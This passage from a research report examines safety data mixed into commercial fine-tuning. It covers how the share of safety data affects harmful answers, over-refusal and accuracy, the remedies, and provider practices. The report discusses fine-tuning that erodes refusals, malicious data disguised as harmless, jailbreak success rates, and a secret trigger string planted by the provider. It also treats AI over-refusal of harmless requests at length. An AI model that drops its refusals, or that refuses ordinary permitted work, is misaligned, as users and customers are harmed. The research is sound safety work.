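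When safety data made up 10% of the mixture, removing the difficult examples raised Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers from 0.6% to 5.0%. But a 30% mixture would contain at least as many difficult examples as a 10% mixture, so a shortage of them could do harm only through dilution. Repeating the experiment with the same proportion of difficult examples at every share would settle whether dilution matters.

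Zhang and colleagues found a more persistent problem with BeaverTails. As they added more of it, models became less safe, which they again attribute to noisy examples. *GR-SAP* independently reports that BeaverTails made models less safe at a 10% share, even after every response labeled unsafe was removed. Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers rose from 6.3% to 31.6%, and Qwen2.5's from 16.4% to 42.2%.

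Raising the share of safety data could make a model less safe if many of the examples contain harmful responses. In one of the candidate examples that Zhang and colleagues ranked lowest, the request asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe response complies. The original model would have refused. A provider that adds many such examples trains the model to help with harmful requests.

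The gains from DataRx partly test this explanation. DataRx chose examples from the same BeaverTails pool as random sampling, at the same 1% ratio, and removed most of the damage to Llama 3. The choice of examples therefore caused most of the harm at that ratio. Zhang and colleagues also report that better selection reduced the damage as the ratio rose.

With Aegis, by contrast, a small amount of safety data greatly reduced harmful answers, but in some cases adding more raised them again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chosen examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the model overfitted to those kinds. The evidence for this is indirect. At a ratio of 1%, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful answers was 13.8% when Aegis was sampled randomly and 5.7% when it was sampled evenly across categories of harm. But the second method also removes examples that aren't refusals of harmful requests, so better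 coverage may not explain the drop. With DataRx, which doesn't balance the categories, the rate was slightly lower still, at 4.6%.

The effect of safety data also depends on the starting model. In *GR-SAP*, adding Aegis data at a 10% share made three of the four models safer but raised OLMo 2's rate of harmful answers from 0.95% to 2.53%. OLMo 2 was already very safe, so imperfect examples could do little to improve it and could make it worse.

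Long safety examples are particularly risky. Eiras and colleagues used only the 100 longest examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. At a mixing rate of 50%, harmful answers from Llama 3 rose from 0% to 39% on one test, although the customer's data was ordinary PIQA. With the regular safety examples at the same rate, harmful answers stayed at 0%. If the rate refers to the size of the training set, the model saw each of the 100 examples at least 80 times. Overfitting might explain the result, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect at a ratio of only 1%. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 53.7% of the time with the longest Aegis examples, compared with 7.5% for random ones. They suggest that refusal depends mainly on the first few words of a response, so a longer response doesn't teach it any better. Long responses may also be more likely to contain some help with the harmful request.

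The format of the safety examples can also matter more than their number. Eiras and colleagues tested training data that a malicious customer had disguised as ordinary PIQA questions. When the safety examples were rewritten in the customer's format, only 1% safety data kept the rate of harmful answers below 5% in most cases. Against one of the disguises, safety examples in other formats never got the rate below 40%, even with 50% safety data.

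### Four shares for a customer with 10,000 examples

A provider that keeps all 10,000 customer examples and wants a safety share of s has to add 10,000 × s/(1 − s) safety examples. If it caps the total at 10,000 instead, it has to drop some of the customer's data. The table shows both options.

| Safety share | Safety examples to add | Extra training | Safety examples per batch of 128 | Customer examples dropped if the total is capped |
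|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 50 |
| 1% | 101 | 1% | 1.3 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 11% | 12.8 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 4,286 | 43% | 38.4 | 3,000 |

Over-refusal should grow from each row to the next if the safety examples are good enough to protect the model. Bianchi and colleagues saw it grow as the share rose from about 0.5% to 9%. Kim and Kim's results suggest that it grows more slowly at higher shares, as long as the responses include a rationale. If the responses are bare refusals, a share of 30% could cause much more over-refusal than 10%.

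Task accuracy should barely change when the share of safety data is 0.5% or 1%. If the provider keeps all the customer's data, the loss depends on how much the safety training conflicts with the customer's training. If the gradients conflict slightly, with a cosine of −0.1, then by the earlier formula, 1 + r × c, the customer loses about 0.1% of the progress at a share of 1%, 1.1% at 10% and 4.3% at 30%. If the provider caps the total number of examples, the customer also loses up to 3,000 training examples. Losing them may not matter for a simple classification task, but it could for a task with many rare cases.

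Style probably also weakens as the share of safety data rises. It began to weaken above the 0.5% that Xiao and colleagues settled on, but nobody has measured it at 10% or 30% in a comparable experiment.

Protection is harder to predict. Carefully chosen examples can give most of it at 1%, and a poor set can make the model less safe at any of these shares. Moving from 10% to 30% might undo part of the benefit, as it did for Llama 3. To reach 30%, the provider would also have to write new safety examples or repeat old ones, because the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues has fewer than 2,500.

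### Is there a scaling law?

The existing results don't support a scaling law, meaning a formula that predicts over-refusal and lost task performance from the safety share, including for models and datasets that researchers didn't use to fit it. In Kim and Kim's experiments, each doubling of the safety set reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that a model answered by an average of 0.3 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording of the refusals. Both extremes come from Llama-3.1-8B, so a formula would have to account for the wording even for a single model. Each curve also has only four measurements, which are too few to establish its shape.

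Protection doesn't consistently rise or fall as the share of safety data grows. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of safety examples at a fixed ratio of 1% changed Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers by up to 55 points, far more than raising the share from 10% to 30% did in *GR-SAP*.

The share may be the wrong variable to measure. At a share of 1%, a customer with 200 examples would get two safety examples, too few to cover weapons, fraud, self-harm and everything else a provider wants the model to refuse. A customer with a million examples would get about 10,000. The two models might differ greatly in protection and over-refusal, but no experiment covered here held the share constant while changing the size of the customer's dataset.

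The results suggest that a small share of good safety examples can provide most of the protection, and that adding more often brings little further benefit. That share was 1% for the rewritten examples of Eiras and colleagues, 10% in *GR-SAP* and 20% for Kim and Kim, who tested no lower share. To find the lowest effective share, a provider would have to test its own models and safety examples on customer datasets of several kinds and sizes.

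## Can the costs be reduced without giving up the protection?

Providers can avoid much of the over-refusal because it comes from their choice of training data. The remedies that most reduce refusals usually let a few more harmful answers through, and none eliminates over-refusal.

Some remedies only improve the safety examples. Dropping the stock refusal statement reduces over-refusal, DataRx selects examples that protect better, and style-matched examples protect better with little loss of style. But stronger protection doesn't by itself teach a model which prompts are safe to answer. In the mathematics fine-tunes of Zhang and colleagues, the safer models generally refused harmless prompts more often. To learn the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, a model also needs harmless examples.

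### Harmless look-alikes with helpful answers

A provider can add pseudo-harmful prompts paired with helpful answers to the training mixture. By the kernel equation, these answers should undo some of the refusal that spreads from the harmful prompts.

In tests by Xue and colleagues, safety training led to fewer refusals of everyday questions when its harmless examples closely resembled harmful requests. They made 248 such look-alikes by cleaning up harmful requests. On Koala, a set of everyday chatbot questions, their altered Llama 3 refused 5% before safety training. After safety training, it refused 57% when the harmless data was about 22,000 Alpaca examples and 21% when it was the 248 look-alikes. With looser paraphrases in place of the look-alikes, it refused between 55% and 60%. Protection was somewhat weaker with the look-alikes than with Alpaca. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench,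 a set of 450 harmful requests, was 86% before safety training, 1.4% after training with Alpaca and 8% after training with the look-alikes.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested adding harmless look-alikes to the safety data for models that already refuse harmful requests, as a provider's model would. They drew 64 responses from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests, and three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. They kept the 2,388 requests that got both harmful and safe responses, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. They then trained the model on either the hardest half of these requests or a random half. In a second version, they alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of harmless ones that also looked like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and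 paired the harmless ones with the model's own helpful answers.

The table shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and the share of harmless requests refused. The third and fourth columns cover two sets of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

| Training data | ASR | Refused, WildJailbreak | Refused, WildGuardMix | Refused, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
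| Ordinary requests only | 13.6% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Without look-alikes, the model refused 74% to 84% of the jailbreak-like harmless requests and about a third of the plain ones. Adding look-alikes cut refusals to between 30% and 51% for the jailbreak-like requests and between 14% and 17% for the plain ones, but the attack success rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points.

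The second row is the nearest equivalent of a plain fine-tune. Compared with it, the random half with look-alikes did not increase refusals on the WildJailbreak requests, but increased them by 16 points on the WildGuardMix requests and 11 points on plain requests. A model that refuses one plain request in six would be useless to most customers. The hardest examples gave better protection but more over-refusal, so choosing them does not improve the trade-off.

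Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of safety as modest, but it mattered more on a second safety test, the harmful requests in WildGuardMix. The original model's ASR was 3.2%. Training on harmful requests alone cut it to below 1%, and with look-alikes it was 2.9% for the hardest half and 4.4% for the random half. The hardest half thus kept only a little of the improvement over the original model, and the random half left the model less safe than the original. Both rates were still below the 5.0% from training on ordinary requests. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, kept more of its over-refusal and still refused 52% to 72% of the jailbreak-like harmless requests.

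These runs used no customer data, and harmful requests made up at least half of every safety mixture. A provider that adds 1% or 10% safety data to a customer's fine-tune should see much less over-refusal to begin with, so the direction of these changes is a better guide than their size.

### Careful answers in place of refusals

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a much larger set of look-alikes, with about 15,000 for training. One model writes a prompt that sounds dangerous but isn't, and a second model judges whether it is safe. The first model then tries again with that feedback. The process keeps a prompt only if at least one of four test models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. Each answer acknowledges that the request could be read as safe or unsafe, answers the safe reading in detail, and adds a caution about the unsafe one.

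They trained five base models on a mix of 1,300 of these examples and 12,000 general ones, so safety data made up 9.8% of the total. The general examples came from either Tulu 3 or OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning. Models trained on Tulu 3 already refused most harmful requests, but OpenThoughts left them largely unprotected. Each cell shows the score without and then with the *FalseReject* examples.

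| Model and general data | Harmful requests handled safely (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless requests answered usefully (OR-Bench, hard subset) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 | 94.7% → 95.6% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 51.3% → 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | 91.8% → 94.7% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 68.6% → 72.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenThoughts | 32.9% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 100% | 81.4% → 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenThoughts | 44.4% → 96.7% | 97.8% → 99.9% | 91.9% → 90.9% |

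With Tulu 3, over-refusal fell by 20 to 24 points with no loss of protection. The two OpenThoughts rows are more surprising because the added examples were answers to harmless prompts and contained no outright refusals, yet they made unprotected models handle nearly all the harmful requests safely. These rows also most closely resemble safety data mixing, because the provider's examples supply almost all the protection.

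However, the scoring favors this method. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as safe when the request is harmful and as useful when the request is harmless, and their examples train models to give such answers. A user who wanted a full answer might not find a partial one useful. Scores rose to 99% on their own test set, but that set came from the same process as the training data, so the OR-Bench results are the fairer measure. The two smallest models have identical OR-Bench scores in both Tulu 3 runs, which looks like a copying error.

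Three of the Tulu 3 models were also attacked with automated jailbreaks. The added safety examples never raised the attack success rate, but the strongest attack still succeeded 84.5% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 87% without them. No such attacks are reported for the OpenThoughts models, so the protection shown for those models may be easy to get around.

The most likely drawback for a customer is a change in style, because every answer in the set follows the same structure. Kim and Kim found that a model can learn to switch between two ways of responding based on a repeated opening. The kitchenware shop's assistant might start explaining the safe and unsafe readings of a question about sharpening knives.

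### Teaching the difference before fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues use look-alikes in an earlier training stage, before the model learns any refusals. The method needs 250 pseudo-harmful prompts, 500 harmful ones, and no answers to either:

1. The training program takes a batch with both kinds of prompt and records the model's internal representation of each at a middle layer.
2. It adjusts the layers up to that point so that prompts of the same kind move closer together and prompts of different kinds move apart. Pairs that are hard to separate get the strongest push.
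3. The later layers stay fixed, and a small additional loss helps to preserve the model's general ability.
4. After two or three passes, ordinary safety data mixing begins.

The method relies on a link between these representations and the kernel. With the later layers fixed, and under some assumptions about how smoothly the model responds to small changes,

size of K(x′, x) ≤ c × h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small error.

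Here h(x) is the representation of prompt x, Q determines how much each direction in that representation counts, and c is a constant. Pushing the two representations apart lowers the right-hand side. The right-hand side is only an upper limit on the kernel, so lowering it doesn't guarantee the measured fall in the kernel.

They also tried adding the 250 pseudo-harmful prompts, with helpful answers, directly to the mixture. The table shows refusals averaged over four test sets that neither method used for training. The last column gives the rate of harmful answers for the three methods, in the same order.

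| Base model | Plain mixing | Look-alikes in the mixture | Earlier contrastive stage | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 28%, 23%, 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% | 5%, 5%, 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 7%, 9%, 9% |

The contrastive stage cut refusals by about half or more in every model. Harmful answers rose by one or two points in the larger models and fell in the smallest.

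Look-alikes in the mixture helped only one model, and the models still refused 16% to 26% of the look-alikes they had trained on. The mixture probably had too few of them, with one for every four refusals, whereas Gupta and colleagues used one for every harmful request. The look-alikes also came from XSTest, so they weren't matched to the safety examples, whereas Xue and colleagues matched theirs.

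The contrastive stage can reduce accuracy more than mixing does. With it, Llama 3 scored 6 points lower on OpenBookQA than with plain mixing, 5 lower on a harder set of science questions and 3 lower on PIQA. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3 points lower on OpenBookQA but 6 and 8 points higher on two other science tests. For both models, a judge model preferred the plainly mixed version's responses about 54% of the time. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of factual knowledge because the method doesn't explicitly protect it.

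Two other methods in the comparison need no extra training because they edit the model's internal activations while it runs. With one of them, Surgical, Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal was almost the same as with the contrastive stage. But the judge preferred Surgical's responses to those of the model trained on the plain data mix only 36% of the time.

### Safe-completions

Another approach is safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, instead of training it to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a request for the battery, current and wiring needed to set off fireworks from 25 meters away. An older model, o3, gave the full specification. GPT-5 declined to give the numbers, pointed to the relevant standards, and offered to draft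 a list of questions for the supplier.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training. In a first, supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response with two reward models:

reward = helpfulness × safety, with both scores between 0 and 1.

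The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. With invented numbers, a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore rewards the model for helping even when it can't do what the user asked.

A controlled experiment compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained with refusal training and one with safe-completions, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Human reviewers who compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts found the safe-completion model more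 helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

The measured gain was small for harmless requests. It was largest in the usefulness of responses to malicious prompts, which matters less to a legitimate customer. Some customers could be worse off, such as a licensed fireworks company, which would have preferred o3's answer.

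These results also don't show that safe-completions would work as examples in a customer's training set. The method's main change is in the reinforcement learning stage, whereas safety data mixing only trains the model to imitate target responses. A provider could mix in examples from the supervised stage, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test those examples separately from the full training process. Their models also learn to reason about OpenAI's written policies before answering, and a customer's short examples without reasoning might train this reasoning out of them. The best available evidence on supervised training with examples of partial help comes from *FalseReject*, which used much smaller base models.

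The fireworks request also shows the limit of every remedy based on look-alikes, which work only when the wording reveals which request is harmless, as it does with killing a Python process. A defender and an attacker can ask the same question about a piece of malware in the same words. No set of examples can teach a model to answer one and refuse the other unless the model has reliable information about who is asking. Some of the loss is therefore unavoidable for such requests, and the provider has to decide how much help to allow.

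### Fewer safety examples, with a hidden cue

Since over-refusal tends to grow with the share of safety data, a provider could also try to get the same protection from fewer examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes a method called BackdoorAlign. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example, so the model learns to associate the string with safe behavior. The provider then adds the same string to every request the finished model receives. With this method, only 11 safety examples restored safety to nearly its original level, with almost no loss of task performance.

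The method works only while the provider controls what reaches the model, so it suits a hosted service but not a model that customers can download. It also might not prevent over-refusal, because the string is attached to harmless requests too, but appeared only with harmful ones during training.

### What the provider has to pay for

The data for most of these remedies costs little compared with training a model, and a provider can reuse it. The table lists the main costs and the kind of training in which researchers tested each remedy.

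| Remedy | Main cost | When it recurs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples the model writes itself (*GR-SAP*) | 13 minutes on one H100 chip | Each base model | Customer-style tasks |
| Close look-alikes (Xue and colleagues) | One rewrite and one check per safety example | Each safety dataset | General safety training |
| Self-mined examples (Gupta and colleagues) | 332,000 responses and 972,000 judgments | Each base model | Safety training only |
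| *FalseReject* | Repeated writing and checking by strong models | Each new dataset | General training |
| Contrastive stage (Lu and colleagues) | 750 sorted prompts and a short extra training stage | Each base model | General training |
| Safe-completions (Yuan and colleagues) | Written policies, two reward models and reinforcement learning | Each base model | Full model development |
| BackdoorAlign | 11 examples, and 150 extra tokens per request | Each fine-tune and every request | Customer-style fine-tuning |

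A provider may not need to generate new refusals, because it has the data from its own safety training. *GR-SAP* tested this on OLMo 2, whose developers published their safety data. The model gave harmful answers 0.60% of the time with a 10% share of the original safety data, and 0.50% of the time with examples it wrote itself. Average accuracy across the five tasks fell by about 0.2 points in both cases.

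A company might have to build its own set of look-alikes instead of using a public one. *FalseReject* draws on eight existing datasets, and at least one of them has a license that forbids commercial use. Adding one look-alike for every safety example doubles the extra training, from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%, so the increase is minor at low mixing ratios.

Adapting the data to each customer could cost much more. A security company needs look-alikes about malware, a clinic needs some about overdoses, and someone has to confirm that each answer is safe to give. Reviewers in the *FalseReject* project took an average of 73 seconds to classify a response. At that rate, checking 250 look-alikes takes about five hours per customer, or 5,000 hours for 1,000 customers. A provider could share one set among all its security customers, or use a model for most of the checking and accept some errors.

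### How far the results apply to customers

Few experiments both use customer-style tasks and measure remedies for over-refusal. *GR-SAP* covers four models and five tasks, but it measures only accuracy and harmful answers. The experiments with look-alikes and the contrastive stage measure over-refusal, but their other training data is general or absent. Zhang and colleagues also measure over-refusal in their mathematics fine-tunes, but they don't use look-alikes.

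The contrastive stage probably has the best chance of carrying over, because its benefit survived three or four passes of training on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, the same procedure a provider would use. But it was applied to base models, and a commercial model has already learned to refuse before a customer fine-tunes it. Look-alikes reduced over-refusal in models with existing safety training, but without a customer's data in the mixture. That data might reduce the need for look-alikes in the customer's own field, or it might dilute them until they have as little effect as the 250 in Lu and colleagues' mixture.

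## What do commercial fine-tuning services do, and what do their customers report?

Among OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, only Amazon documents mixing safety data into customers' fine-tuning data, and its customers choose whether to do so. OpenAI and Microsoft reject training files that look harmful and block tuned models that fail a safety test. Customers have complained about both kinds of check, but their complaints don't measure how much over-refusal or lost task performance mixing would cause.

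| Service | Before training | After training | While the model is in use | Safety data mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Screens the training file | Tests the model and can block it | May restrict users over suspicious activity | None described |
| Microsoft (OpenAI's models) | Screens the training file | Tests the model and can block it | Filters prompts and responses | None described |
| Google (Gemini) | No safety check described | Optional quality tests | Filters responses | None described |
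| Amazon (Nova Forge) | No safety check described | Optional safety tests | Moderates responses | Optional |

The table reflects what the companies publish for customers, and any of them may do more than that.

### Screening and testing

OpenAI tests every tuned model before deployment. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, current in June 2026, lists 13 categories of harm, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many responses fail for the model to meet the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test requests.

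None of the 13 categories covers unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused every request could pass. If a model fails, OpenAI suggests that the customer use its published rules for model behavior to decide what training data to add. A customer who added refusals would be mixing in safety data themselves, and could end up with the same over-refusal.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 in 2025, a job fails if the training data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks the model if it produces harmful content too often. Customers can't change these thresholds, but they don't pay for a job that fails either check. Separate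 filters, which customers can configure, check prompts and responses once the model is in use.

Google's guides describe much less. As of July 2026, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the steps from uploading data to trying out the tuned model, but it doesn't describe a safety screen or a safety test. It does describe an optional evaluation of qualities such as fluency. An earlier overview from Google Cloud limits the dataset's size but not its content. Google may still run checks that it doesn't describe. It does document filters on the finished model's responses. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behavior. Such a filter can block a harmless response, but it can't change the model's style or make the model worse at mathematics, as training on safety examples might.

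### Does OpenAI add examples without telling customers?

The most direct evidence is a single support reply that a researcher quoted on an online forum. The researcher had fine-tuned GPT-4o and asked OpenAI whether its fine-tuning service altered the training data or used hidden instructions. OpenAI replied that it adds no examples or hidden system prompts and simply trains the model on the customer's data.

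This is weak evidence because it is secondhand and support staff may not know every detail of the training process. The researcher assumed the reply covered ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o, not the reinforcement fine-tuning of o1 that OpenAI had recently opened to early testers, but the question hadn't named a model. OpenAI could also have changed its process since.

Experiments by Qi and colleagues offer some indirect support. GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more harmful when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca in 2023, so if OpenAI was already mixing in safety data, it wasn't enough to prevent this.

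### Amazon's optional safety data

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Nova Forge, a service for customizing Amazon's Nova models. Customers can blend their own data with samples from the datasets Amazon used to train Nova. According to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one category of this data, labeled "rai" for responsible AI, contains scenarios about ethics and safety. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* presents blending as a way to preserve a model's general skills and "safety benefits" while it learns the customer's specialty.

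AWS gives four example mixtures, each half customer data and half Nova data. The table shows how much safety data each contains. The Nova 2.0 text mixture has two safety categories, one of them with worked reasoning, and its figure in the table includes both.

| Example mixture | Share of the Nova data | Share of the whole mixture | Relative to customer data (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0, text | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
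| Nova 2.0, text | 1.5% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Nova 1.0, text and images | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Nova 2.0, text and images | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The usual conversion between r and s doesn't work here because most of the added data has nothing to do with safety. About half of the Nova data in the first mixture is ordinary conversation. According to the kernel equation, these harmless examples should limit how far refusals spread.

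Mixing in about 1% safety data protected models well in some experiments, when the examples were good. However, AWS doesn't say how many of its safety examples are refusals, and its guide gives no rates of harmful answers or over-refusal for any mixture.

Customers can also leave the safety data out. AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*, a guide for programmers, explains how to set the percentage of customer data anywhere from 0 to 100 and choose which Nova categories make up the rest. Its example uses 70% customer data, 21% mathematics and 9% code, with no safety data. AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to fine-tune the finished Nova model without mixing.

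For customers who also want to keep general abilities, AWS recommends starting from an earlier version of the model and mixing in Nova data. These earlier versions haven't had safety training, which Amazon does in the last stage of development. A customer who starts from one and leaves out the safety category would depend mostly on Amazon's moderation of the finished model's responses.

AWS also lets approved customers loosen that moderation to allow more content about security, or about weapons, drugs, profanity and other sensitive subjects. This could help a security company that trains its model to explain malware. AWS suggests that these customers adjust the share of safety data to match the settings. Some controls stay on for everyone, including those that protect children and privacy. Customers are responsible for testing whether their model is safe enough for their purposes. AWS's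 *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that AWS also runs automated checks for abuse once a model is in use.

Amazon has published one result on how much task performance customers might lose by mixing its data into their fine-tunes, though it used general data rather than safety data. *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (AWS News, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Nova 2 Lite on customer data alone raised its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 17 points, from 0.387 to 0.554. With 25% Nova data in the mixture, the score rose by only 12 points, but the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. Its accuracy on MMLU was 75% before fine-tuning, 47% after training on customer data alone and 74% after mixed training.

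The customer's model therefore scored about 5 points lower on the task than a plain fine-tune. If the loss were proportional to the share of added data, a 0.5% share would lower the score by about 0.1 points. This estimate is rough because refusals may conflict with a customer's task more or less than general data does.

### Rejected files and failed tests

On OpenAI's developer forum, many of the complaints are about files that customers consider harmless. In August 2025, one customer started the thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* after running every example in a file through OpenAI's public moderation tool. The tool flagged hardly any of them, but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe.

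In the October 2025 thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reported that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. This customer had used the same moderation tool with a very strict threshold, and it had flagged nothing. A second person in the thread complained that they had invested time and money in a dataset and OpenAI blocked it a month later.

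These reports suggest that OpenAI's screening is stricter than its public tool, differs between models and changes over time. They don't prove that OpenAI was wrong to reject the files. Its error message covers both datasets meant to produce harmful outputs and those with too many harmful examples, so a file could fail even if each example looks harmless on its own. But customers can't tell from the message which of the two applies, so the problem is hard to fix.

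Other customers passed the screening, but their finished models failed the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, also from October 2025, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the tuned model failed. The customer then retrained with a dataset, settings and random seed that had previously produced a passing model, and the new model failed too. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, and new jobs should work. The reply refers to OpenAI in the third person, so it may not have come from an employee.

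If the reply is accurate, OpenAI's test was probably at fault. But a customer with harmless data can't assume that every failure is a mistake, because harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, as Alpaca did.

Sometimes OpenAI's safety test doesn't produce a result. In February 2026, a customer's job finished training in about 47 minutes, then failed because the test, "refusals_v3", kept hitting an internal error (*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*). Several people had reported errors in the same test in October 2025, in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*. The error messages listed categories such as hate and sexual content, although one customer's data had nothing to do with either.

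Microsoft's customers have similar complaints. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organization that had permission to modify the filters on its finished models but still couldn't train a classifier. Microsoft's screening rejected the data because it contained violent examples, which the classifier needed to learn its task. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a customer removed everything that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, but Microsoft still rejected the remaining data.

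All these problems come from screening and testing, not from safety data mixing. A rejected file delays the customer, who sometimes also has to remove examples that the task requires. With mixing, the customer would get a working model that might refuse more requests or write in a different voice. None of the customers in these threads complained of that, but a customer who noticed extra refusals could not easily trace them to examples that a provider had added.

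The posts also can't show how common rejections are, because customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to write about them. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the number of files the company rejects or models it blocks.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down the service. It set the following timetable for new training jobs and for the shutdown of existing models:

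| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new training jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

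The October date comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026. OpenAI added the last date on October 14, 2026. In May, it had promised to keep tuned models running until it retired their base models, which sounded open-ended. Under the current schedule, a customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use it for about eight days. OpenAI gave three months' notice of these shutdowns, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

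OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that writing better prompts has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted reasons don't include safety or the cost of screening.

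Customers suggested other motives. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the customer who started the thread thought the company might be saving money. Neither offered evidence. Another customer in the first thread worried about having wasted money on a tuned model.

Customers who still want a tuned OpenAI model may be able to use Microsoft's service. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until March 31, 2027. Customers can train the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini until Microsoft retires each base model, and can use their tuned versions for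 another year. The post invites OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and fine-tune again, so their files would have to pass Microsoft's screening.

Google still offers fine-tuning of Gemini, and Sawers reports that Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude. Customers can also use a service such as Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, to tune a model whose weights are publicly available. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* allow the company to review customers' data and activity but don't require it to. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also applies to modified versions of the company's own models. These terms contractually limit how customers use a model but don't change how the model responds.

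## Do these costs give providers a reason to weaken the protection?

In principle, these costs give providers a reason to weaken the protection. A provider loses business when its customers' models refuse harmless requests, but it bears only part of the harm that a less protected model causes. The most profitable amount of safety data may therefore be lower than it would be if the provider bore all the harm. The strength of this incentive is uncertain, and the claim that providers weaken mixing for commercial reasons is inferred from it. Amazon, the one large provider that documents mixing, openly lets customers leave the safety data out.

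### The steps of the argument

| Premise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data makes the tuned model less useful to the customer | Measured | Over-refusal rises; accuracy barely changes at low shares |
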